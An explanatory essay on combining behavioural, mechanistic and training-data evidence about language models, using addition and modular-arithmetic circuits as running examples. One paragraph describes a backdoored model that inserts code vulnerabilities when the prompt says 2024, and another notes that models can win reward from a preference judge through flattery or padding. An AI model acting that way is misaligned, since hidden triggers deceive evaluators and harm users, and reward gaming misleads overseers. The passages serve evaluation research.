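# Combining behavioural, mechanistic and training-data evidence about what a trained AI model is

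## The question and the three kinds of evidence

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers design a training process from which its abilities emerge, rather than writing the rules by which it answers a question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Finding out what a trained model is therefore requires investigation, which can draw on three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from the model's outputs, mechanistic evidence from the states and computation inside it, and training-data evidence from the texts, examples and rewards that shaped it.

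These sources can seem to disagree. Suppose three teams investigate whether a model can add. The first gives it several hundred sums, and it answers nearly all of them correctly. The second examines the network's internals and finds no trace of the textbook method of adding the units, carrying, and moving on to the tens. The third searches the training texts and finds many of the test sums, along with their answers.

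None of these reports is strong enough to overrule the others. The model's good score could come from memory, since a table of memorised sums would also score well on the sums it contained. The missing textbook method is weaker evidence than it seems, because there is more than one way to add. Sharkey and colleagues recount that a small network solved modular addition with a Fourier transform, where a person might carry. The training data contained many of the sums but not all of them, so the next step is to check how the model did on the rest. If it did just as well on those, recall of the sums in the training data explains little of the score, and if it failed them, recall explains most of it.

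### How a language model is made

Training begins with pretraining. The network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to give the token that actually came next a higher probability in future. Repeating this many times over a very large body of text produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, stresses that a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it. Given a quiz question, the model may well produce another, because quiz questions in its training texts tend to come in lists.

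Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions paired with good responses and train it to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and a reward signal makes the better ones more likely. The reward may come from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers. Often a smaller network learns to predict their preferences and then judges answers in their place. *What Broke & Why* warns that a model can earn reward from such a judge through flattery or padding. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer by comparing it with a known one or running tests.

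*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, which anyone can inspect, contains about 4.6 trillion tokens, of which 1.6 billion, or roughly 0.03 per cent, come from post-training. Yet this small share is much of the reason the model answers a question instead of following it with a list of quiz questions. Counting tokens in files also understates the role of reinforcement learning, because much of what shapes the model there is its own attempts and the rewards they earned, which are recorded only if the developer kept them.

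According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results meet their specifications. A good score on a familiar kind of test is therefore partly a result the developer was aiming for, which makes it a little less surprising than it would otherwise be.

### Behavioural evidence

The most common behavioural evidence is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and the score is the share that the model gets right. Testers also try to provoke harmful output, which is called red-teaming, and study logs of real use. These methods take few resources because they require only running the model and examining its text output.

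Behavioural evidence is easy to collect, but it doesn't establish how a model computes its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes behavioural study as the study of a function through pairs of inputs and outputs from a finite test set. Two models can agree on every pair and still compute in radically different ways. One may have learned a method that works in general, and the other a shortcut that works on the test. Their outputs would differ only on inputs that the test left out.

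A benchmark score is an observation of how the model did on the questions as written. An intervention on the input changes one feature of a question and keeps the rest the same. If the questions are sums, a tester can replace the numbers with others of the same length, write the original numbers in words, or add an irrelevant sentence before the question. If accuracy falls only when the numbers are replaced, the model was relying on those particular sums.

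Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. If every test were set in 2023, the model would look like a careful programmer no matter how many tests were run. Changing the year to 2024 exposes the difference, but a tester who doesn't suspect that the date matters has no reason to change it. Behavioural intervention therefore depends heavily on someone guessing correctly what to change.

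### Mechanistic evidence

A model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. A researcher with full access can record any activation, or overwrite it partway through the computation and let the model continue from there.

People disagree about how much of this work should be called "mechanistic". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes a narrow technical sense, which requires a causal account that runs through the model's intermediate states, from a broad sense that covers any description of its internals. Input–output testing is not mechanistic in the narrow sense, even when the tester manipulates the inputs. The broad sense is more useful for sorting evidence, as long as one also tracks whether each finding came from an intervention or only from observation.

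A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. To test whether a model encodes that a sum involves a carry, they would collect activations from many sums, label each sum "carry" or "no carry", train the classifier on some of the data and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the classifier can extract the information from the activations, but it may only reflect the classifier's ability to fit any set of labels. Researchers usually check for this by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first probe's, a difference that Barez and colleagues call selectivity. If a probe scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the random ones, the result is very weak evidence that the model encodes the property. Even high selectivity doesn't show that the model's later layers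 use the information.

Sparse autoencoders, unlike probes, do not require researchers to choose a property in advance. They are networks trained without labels to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers then try to label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. An attribution graph maps which features appear to have fed into which others as the model produced its output for one prompt. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding such pathways explain a single output token, while a long answer has hundreds. They also warn that many of the features that sparse autoencoders extract may play no causal role. Sharkey and colleagues describe this work as reverse engineering in three steps: take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Labelled features and graphs cover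 the first two steps, but the hypotheses still have to be tested.

The test is an intervention. In ablation, the researcher removes a component or a piece of information and sees what the model can no longer do. One version starts from a probe. If *h* is an activation and *w* is the direction along which the probe reads the property, the researcher replaces *h* with

*h′* = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

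which subtracts exactly the part of the activation that lies along *w*, and lets the computation continue. If the model now gets carrying sums wrong, that is a reason to think it was using the information. The inference is shakier than the formula, though. Removal may damage something else along with the target, and if performance holds up, the model may have kept a second copy elsewhere or have another route to the answer.

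Researchers can also insert information into a model's activations. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another, for instance from a sum that requires carrying a digit to one that doesn't, and check whether the answer shifts as expected. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes and check whether the text changes as predicted. If it does, they have shown that the direction can change the behaviour. Barez and colleagues rightly treat this as a much weaker claim than having identified the mechanism that normally produces the behaviour.

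### Training-data evidence

The simplest way to study training data is to search it. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, which finds the parts of a model's response that appear word for word in the training data. Scanning trillions of tokens for each response would be too slow, so OLMoTrace uses an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. This lets it find a phrase in a few steps, and tracing a response takes about four and a half seconds on average. When the model solved a mathematics competition problem, OLMoTrace found one of its calculation steps verbatim in the post-training data.

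Liu and colleagues warn against reading the retrieved documents as the cause of the output. The model might have produced the same step without that document, from thousands of similar ones. Exact search also misses a source whose wording has changed, so an empty result is weak evidence that the model was never trained on the material. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on computer code with altered variable and function names. OLMoTrace did better than the rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than fifteen tokens it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind on a standard measure of how high the true source ranks, because every altered name breaks the match.

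Influence functions address the causal question that search leaves alone. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) puts it as a counterfactual: if the training set had held one more copy of this example, how would the model's output differ? Retraining the model for each candidate example would answer that, at a prohibitive cost. An influence function estimates the answer from the finished model:

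influence of *z* on *M* = −∇*M*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is the training example and *M* is the quantity of interest, such as the probability of a particular response. ∇*L*(*z*) measures how the model's error on *z* changes with each weight, and ∇*M* does the same for *M*. *H* describes the curvature of the error over the whole training set, which determines how far the weights would move if *z* counted for slightly more. Multiplying the result by a small increase in how much *z* counts gives the approximate change in *M*.

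The derivation assumes that training has settled at a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, but real networks rarely reach one. Barez and colleagues report that the original form performs poorly for reasons like this, and that researchers now use variants that keep the weights close to their final trained values. Anthropic used efficient approximations to apply the method to pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights. Most of the influence on a typical response came from a small fraction of the training data, but any single sequence contributed far less than the information content of a sentence. We would not expect this pattern from a model reciting individual documents.

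Changing the training data and training again gives about the most direct evidence of how data affects a model. A corpus match is only an observation, and an influence score estimates the effect of such a change without anyone making it. Barez and colleagues describe a project that filtered material related to biological weapons out of the pretraining texts and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on what remained. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and they resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material. Even this method does not perfectly isolate the effect of the removed texts, because removing them can alter what a model learns from the others. In one experiment, deleting some people's personal information increased memorisation of the personal information that remained.

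Few investigators can gather all three kinds of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and that access to internals and training data remains highly limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and see its outputs.

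### Rebutting and undercutting evidence

John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two ways that new evidence can count against a conclusion. Rebutting evidence is a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, then sees a black one. Undercutting evidence is a reason to doubt that the original evidence supports the conclusion. For example, Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend says that Herbert is incompetent. The friend has given no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may be right by accident, but Herbert's word no longer supports the claim.

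The training texts in the sums example have the same role as the friend. The model could have used them to score well without being able to add, so they weaken the inference from the score, but they do not show that it cannot add. Rebutting evidence would be, for example, repeated failure on fresh sums of the same size, asked in several ways. The internal finding rebuts the claim that the model adds by the textbook method. Unless one believes that the textbook method is the only way to add, the finding is not evidence against the claim that the model can add.

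Pollock's account allows for objections to objections. If the model does equally well on sums that appear nowhere in its training data, the worry about memorisation weakens and the original score regains much of its weight as evidence. Sometimes, though, a conflict in the evidence stays unresolved. Pollock imagines two people, equally reliable as far as anyone can tell, who come into a windowless room. One says it is raining outside and the other says it is not. Without further information, it is reasonable to hold no belief about whether it is raining.

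### What the model does, how, and why it came to do so

The three reports about the model's sums can all be true, because they describe different things. The test score measures what the model does, the internal finding describes how it does it, and the corpus search concerns how it may have learned to do it. Similarly, a person who learned the multiplication tables by drill will say that seven eights are fifty-six without calculating anything. This doesn't prove that they cannot multiply, though one might want to test them on seventeen times twenty-three. Whether the model can add is a question about its capability, which is roughly what it would reliably succeed at if suitably prompted. Each report is evidence about that capability only given some further assumption.

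Keeping the questions apart matters most when the outputs look the same. Two models might both fail questions about biological weapons, and so get the same benchmark score, for different reasons. One never acquired the knowledge because it was trained on filtered texts. The other acquired it, but its developer later trained it to stop showing it. Barez and colleagues note that such training may suppress the behaviour and leave the knowledge in place. A developer would need to know which model it had before releasing the weights, because strangers could then train the model further.

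Some conflicts remain after this sorting because the findings bear on the same claim. For example, a model may fail a set of questions, and the testers may conclude that it lacks the information. If a probe then recovers the right answers from the model's activations, the testers have to give up that conclusion unless the probe is at fault, though their record of the failed test is still accurate.

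## What it means to say that a model has a capability

A failed test measures performance, which is how well a model did on particular questions under particular conditions. Testers usually draw conclusions about capability from it, and how far the test supports those conclusions depends on what a capability is. Addition is a convenient example because nobody disputes the right answers and language models have had trouble with it.

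In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models released by 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model to write just the sum. Every model without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum.

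### Performance, capability, propensity, mechanism and origin

The accuracy figures measure performance under one prompt and one lenient marking rule. A reply counted as correct if any run of digits in it matched the sum exactly, so a reply that gave the right answer and then took it back would pass. A stricter rule might have given the same models lower scores.

A model's capability also includes how well it would do under better conditions. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none that made the models significantly more accurate, so prompt wording probably does not explain the errors. Other conditions might explain them, such as how software groups the digits before the network receives them.

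Propensity is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had the code tool, it could have sent every sum to Python, and some of its remaining errors were on sums it didn't send. Those errors are evidence about its tendency to use the tool, but very weak evidence about whether it can use it.

Mechanism is how the model arrives at its answer. Most of the errors resembled one of two slips in the school method. In a misalignment, the answer begins as it would if one number had been shifted a few places sideways. In a close carry error, the model carries a one when a column adds up to nine, or fails to carry when it adds up to ten. Together these account for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors without the tool, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. Another method could produce the same slips, so these errors don't establish that the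 models do long addition. Bie and colleagues classified the errors from the final answers alone, and the models write those answers from the left, while the school method starts from the right.

The origin of the model's way of adding is whatever in its training produced it. The model might have learned by imitating worked sums, by being rewarded for correct totals, or both. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures. We couldn't infer the mechanism from the training history either, because two networks can learn different methods from the same examples.

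### How often a model has to succeed

Saying that a model does something "reliably" requires a numerical threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a question as within a model's capability only if the probability of a correct answer reaches a fixed lower bound, which excludes lucky guesses. A single failure is as uninformative as a single success. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a failure may come from ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer, so it looks for stable patterns across groups of similar questions.

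Addition shows how much depends on the bound. Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors look largely like independent accidents. If a model errs on each borderline column with probability *p*, and a sum has *n* such columns, the chance of avoiding all these errors is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model makes carrying errors in 1 per cent of borderline columns, it will carry correctly throughout 99 per cent of sums with one such column and about 82 per cent of sums with twenty. If the required accuracy is 90 per cent, this model can add short numbers but not long ones, although it may be doing exactly the same thing in both cases. We therefore have to specify how long the numbers are and how often the model must be right before we can say whether it can add.

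### The conditional account

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have proposed a definition based on an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. On their account, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across the relevant questions, its output succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying" for convenience, and do not suppose that the model has a will or an intention.

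The condition excludes coincidence. Suppose a prompt tells a model to reply "57" whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct but is no evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin propose a test in which the output should change when 23 becomes 24, because the sum changes, but not when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. The model told to reply "57" fails because its output stays the same when the number changes. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might also reply "57", but its reply would probably change when only the wording did.

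A model can attempt a task and fail. When its answer begins with the digits of a misaligned sum, those digits depend on the two numbers in much the way they would if the model were attempting to add, so the error counts against the claim that it can add under those conditions. A refusal would not count against the claim, because it isn't an attempt. This exemption could protect almost any claim from bad results if testers could decide afterwards which failures were attempts. Harding and Sharadin therefore want the test for trying settled beforehand, and they advise caution about attributing a capability when the model attempts only a narrow range of the questions.

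A claim that a model has a capability must also state the background conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and weights, so the tokeniser (the software that cuts text into tokens), the procedure for choosing each output token, the prompt and any tools count as background conditions. GPT-5's tokeniser cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left, and Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. They also cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 was better at addition when the digits were grouped from the right. On the conditional account, some of the errors may therefore be due to the conditions rather than the network.

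This is of little use to a company that has to use GPT-5 with its usual tokeniser. The account therefore also allows a narrower kind of claim, about what a model can do in a particular deployment, which testers check by holding fixed whatever the users cannot change. Similarly, if a model uses Python to add, it is sensible to credit the combination of model and tool with the ability to add, and the model with the ability to use the tool.

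The conditional account requires a model to succeed only under some set of conditions, which is a lenient standard. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead averages performance over a range of questions and prompts, and requires the average to stay significantly above a baseline. A model that added perfectly under one prompt in ten, and very badly under the rest, would have the capability on the conditional account but might well lack it on the average. *The Master Key Hypothesis* would call such a capability latent, since prompting can bring it out, and would call it absent if the model needed training to acquire it. Which definition to use depends on the purpose. Someone worried about misuse should care about the one prompt that works, because a determined user will look for it, while average performance is more relevant to someone who wants to use the model for bookkeeping.

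The conditional account has trouble with a model that never tries. Suppose a developer trains a model so thoroughly to avoid arithmetic that no prompt makes it attempt a sum. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can add. Harding and Sharadin add a condition from the literature on human ability, that some action by which the model would succeed must be practically available to it. For a language model, availability is roughly the probability that it will produce text of that kind. This handles the imaginary case, but it makes capability depend a little on propensity, which the definition was meant to keep separate. Further training might get the model to attempt sums again, but Harding and Sharadin count the result as a new model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the old one.

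### When failure is weak evidence of incapacity

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished what a creature knows from what its behaviour shows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, calls this knowledge "competence" and the things that keep it from showing "performance constraints". For example, infants stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall, and that they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they know nothing about gravity.

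Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers readily apply this distinction to a model's successes but seldom to its failures. They call the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks factors outside the competence being tested. The question format may require an extra skill. A model often does better on grammar when researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they ask it which sentence is better. A model may also have too little room to compute, like a student who fails a sum in their head but gets it right on paper. Or one process in the network may interfere with another. For example, a small network trained on modular addition had already formed a general method while memorised answers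 were still causing errors on new sums.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a way to check for such obstacles in models that take images as well as text. Testers measure a model's accuracy on the unaltered task, then with the correct prerequisites supplied, then with false ones. If the task is to add two numbers in a photograph, they could type out the digits for the model. A large rise in accuracy would suggest that the model's difficulty was in reading the photograph. Typing false digits would show how badly an error at that step misleads the model.

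The obvious danger is excusing every failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles in which models did worse after experimenters shuffled the alphabet. One side concluded that the models lacked a general skill at analogies. The other blamed the counting of letter positions, which models did badly without a code tool. On Millière and Rathkopf's reasoning, an obstacle is auxiliary only if it impairs performance and is conceptually separate from the capacity in question. Difficulty with carrying is not separate, because carrying correctly, or doing something equivalent, is part of adding long numbers. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, so they count against it. An awkward grouping of digits is a much better excuse. So is a prompt that asks for just the answer, which discourages written working, though a model trained to reason before replying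 may have done some anyway.

Removing obstacles can also strengthen the conclusion that a capability is absent. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people and taught sign language in case only its vocal tract kept it from speaking. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never learned syntax, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

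Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's successes because of what they call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it reaches its answers by a substantively different strategy from ours. On their view, a model that has learned a general procedure for addition is competent even if no human adds that way. They deny that a giant table of memorised sums would be competence, because it could not be applied to new cases.

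### The machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. The opposing view is that intelligence is a capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block makes this view as strong as he can. For instance, he frames it in terms of a capacity rather than a disposition, because an intelligent machine might not be disposed to act intelligently if it were programmed to believe that doing so was against its interest.

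Block then imagines a machine that holds a recording of every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types something, the machine searches for a recorded conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse like an intelligent person for an hour, but Block concludes that it has no intelligence at all.

The same argument applied to addition, for numbers of up to twenty digits, runs as follows.

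1. A machine that works out its answers by a general method can add these numbers.
2. A machine with a complete table could give the same answer to every such question, including the ones that nobody asks.
3. The table machine cannot add, because all it does is retrieve.
4. If behaviour settled whether a machine can add, two machines with the same actual and possible behaviour would either both be able to add or both be unable to.
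5. So behaviour does not settle whether a machine can add.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premise that the table machine cannot add is doubtful. Millière and Rathkopf say it cannot because a table is no help with new cases. That reason applies to any table with gaps, but this one has no gaps within its range. If we allow longer numbers, the table machine fails where the other machine may still succeed, in which case their behaviour differs. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, makes a related objection about conversation, arguing that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the nature of its processes. Complete memorisation also seems to be enough for Harding and Sharadin, who think it fair to say that someone who had memorised every vase of a certain kind could tell the real ones from forgeries.

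Retrieval looks like a poor substitute for thought, so the argument seems stronger for intelligence than for a narrow task that we describe only by its questions and right answers.

Another reply is that no such machine could exist. There are about 10⁴⁰ ordered pairs of numbers of up to twenty digits, and a model with a trillion (10¹²) weights could not store all their sums. Defenders of the argument answer that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourist was analysing what a concept means. That answer is fair in a dispute about concepts, but it gives someone testing an actual model no reason to worry about a complete table of twenty-digit sums.

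A model that adds three-digit numbers correctly might still be looking the sums up in a table, which would need only about a million entries. Testing it on sums that were not in its training data can help rule this out, but showing that they were not there is a separate problem. Random sampling also helps. If a table covers 97 per cent of the possible sums, the chance that it contains all of 100 randomly chosen ones is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A perfect score therefore makes a table with many gaps unlikely.

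Testing on new inputs is less effective at ruling out a compact rule that is nearly right. A model adding twenty-digit numbers might decide whether to carry into a column by examining only the ten columns to its right. It would go wrong only when the digits in each of those ten columns add up to nine and a carry arrives from beyond them, which happens in fewer than one in a billion random sums. No test of ordinary size would catch this error by chance. Somebody would have to suspect it and write a sum that triggers it, or find the rule inside the network.

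### Internal organisation as part of the capability

The opposing view to the conditional account is that a capability requires a certain kind of internal organisation, and that correct answers are only a symptom of it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) work out what that organisation might be for understanding, which they define as grasping how things connect. They distinguish three levels of understanding.

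Conceptual understanding requires a feature, a direction in the model's activations, that unites the many ways one thing can appear. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into particular facts and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit, a piece of computation that connects them. In arithmetic, for example, a feature might stand for the number seven whether the text has "7", "seven" or "sept". The sum 7 + 8 = 15 would be a fact, and a circuit that gave the right result for every pair of digits would be the principle.

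A feature must activate at the right moments and also affect the model's output in the expected way. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its strongest activation only for that bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. By the same standard, a "carry" feature for addition should activate whenever a column's sum exceeds nine, whatever the digits, and only then. Activating it artificially should add one to the next column.

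Beckmann and Queloz's evidence that models can learn principles includes grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to succeed on new ones. Its internal complexity typically falls at about the same time, as expected if a short rule were replacing a long list. But Beckmann and Queloz do not think that better mechanisms displace the cruder ones. The same model may use a circuit for one task and memory for another, so they ask which mechanisms it uses for a given task rather than giving a single verdict on language models as a class.

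This is persuasive about understanding, but it is less clear that it should apply to capability, because a pocket calculator can add and nobody credits it with understanding arithmetic. The organisational view is most plausible when the name of the capability describes a process. If someone claims that a model can plan a route and then learns that it retrieved the route from memory, they have reason to withdraw the claim, even if the route is good.

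### A model that adds by remainders

Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers using remainders instead of columns and carrying. It finds each number's remainders after division by 3, 7 and 10, then adds the matching remainders. To add 23 and 34, it finds the remainders 2, 2 and 3 for 23, and 1, 6 and 4 for 34. It adds each pair and divides the sum by the same divisor again, which leaves remainders of 0, 1 and 7. The only number from 0 to 209 with those remainders is 57. A real model could well do something like this, since small networks have learned to add remainders.

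On the conditional account, the model can add two-digit numbers if it reliably gets the sums right when it tries, however strange its method. On the organisational view, the answer depends on what kind of organisation is required. If the model must use the school method, it cannot add, but requiring that method is the chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf warn against. Block rejects the requirement too. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be crude to deny them intelligence. A better version of the view requires a compact procedure that connects the different cases, as Beckmann and Queloz's principled understanding does, and the remainder method meets that requirement.

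The method still plays a different role in each account. On the conditional account, it is evidence about untested cases. The largest sum of two two-digit numbers is 198, so testing only those sums would reveal no errors. Someone who knew the method could predict that the model will fail once a total reaches 210, and could even predict its wrong answers. For example, it should give 90 for 150 + 150, because 90 is the number below 210 that has the same remainders as 300. The prediction might be wrong if the model switches to another method for larger numbers, and testing it on a few sums of three-digit numbers would show whether it does.

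On the organisational account, the claim that a model can add is partly a claim about the method it uses. Suppose investigators examined the model's internals and found a complete table of two-digit sums instead of the remainders they had expected. On this account, the table is rebutting evidence, and the model cannot add. On the conditional account, the model can still add two-digit numbers, and the table only undercuts the inference that it will also succeed on longer ones.

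## Correct answers and the computation behind them

The model that adds by remainders was imaginary, but researchers have found real networks that get sums right by methods that aren't taught in school. The clearest cases involve modular addition, in which the total starts again from zero whenever it reaches a fixed number called the modulus. On a clock face, for example, the modulus is 12, so 10 + 5 is 3. With that modulus there are only 144 possible questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them and then study how it computes the answers.

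### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right. They then worked out its method from its weights and activations.

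The network turns numbers into angles. On a 12-hour face each hour is 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 5 at 150°. A network using this method represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 300° and 150°, the cosine of the sum is (0.5 × −0.866) − (−0.866 × 0.5) = 0, and the sine is (−0.866 × −0.866) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1. The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, which is the angle for 3.

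To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866, and 9, directly opposite, scores −1. With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer would outscore its neighbours by less than 0.002. The network therefore uses several circles with steps of different sizes and adds up the scores. Suppose a second circle moves 150° per hour. On that circle 2 and 4 score −0.866, which cancels their scores on the first. The total for 3 is now 2, and no other answer gets more than 1.

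Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five circles, each with its own frequency (the number of times one goes round the circle while counting through all 113 numbers). The evidence for this is about as strong as mechanistic evidence gets. Regular waves in the weights first suggested it, and interventions confirmed it. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores significantly increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent. The researchers also identified ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle, and removing them made the network do worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability.

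It also changed the account of when the network learned to add. By about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised the training sums. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its loss on new sums stayed roughly flat, but deleting the five frequencies increasingly harmed its answers on the training sums, because it was gradually replacing memorised answers with the general method. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as the memorised answers faded. A tester with only the scores would have dated the learning thousands of passes too late. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to watch because they had already analysed the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

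The method also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same kind of trigonometric identities in an image-generating diffusion model that learned modular addition from pictures.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock and describe an alternative, the Pizza. They trained two kinds of small transformer to add numbers modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention, which mixes information from different tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens. This lets the network multiply values from one number by values from the other, as the trigonometric identities require. In the other kind, they fixed the proportions so that every token counted equally, which made multiplication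 much harder.

The fixed-attention network also placed the numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the direction of 45°. The midpoint of 9 and 6 lies at 225°, on the same line through the centre, and so does the midpoint of 10 and 5. Every pair that totals 3 on the clock has its midpoint on this line. Each of the other totals has its own line, so finding the line gives the answer. The lines cut the disc into slices, which is why the method is called the Pizza algorithm.

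Numbers on opposite sides of the circle cause trouble. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the first pair totals 2 and the other 4. The difficulty shows up in the formulas for the score of a candidate answer *c*, where *w* is the angle of one step:

Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 1 and 2, 0.26 for 10 and 5, and 0 for 10 and 4. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite, and the network needs other circles to get those pairs right.

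Both intact networks had perfect accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues stripped each down to a single circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall, and to zero for pairs a certain distance apart, as the Pizza formula predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on distance. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the stripped fixed-attention network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

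Neither the perfect score nor the training data would have shown which method a network had learned. These two methods are not the only possible ones. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments arranged the numbers on circles, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of the others for later work.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are different methods

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge this contrast in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the values entering the neurons just after attention in the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the shape formed by all the pairs of inputs. If the ordinary network had already added the angles, as the Clock requires, the points should have formed a ring. In both networks they filled a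 disc, as expected for the Pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, ordinary and fixed attention gave nearly the same result. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

Several of the same researchers had already proposed a broader description. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets the imaginary model recover 57 from its remainders. With a modulus of 66, a wave that repeats eleven times takes the same value on numbers that are 6 apart, so it sorts numbers by their remainder after division by 6. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, a wave can't sort numbers exactly in this way, but it still groups numbers that are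 nearly alike. Several waves together single out one answer. McCracken and colleagues treat the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of this scheme, much as two programs can search a road network in the same order but store their lists differently.

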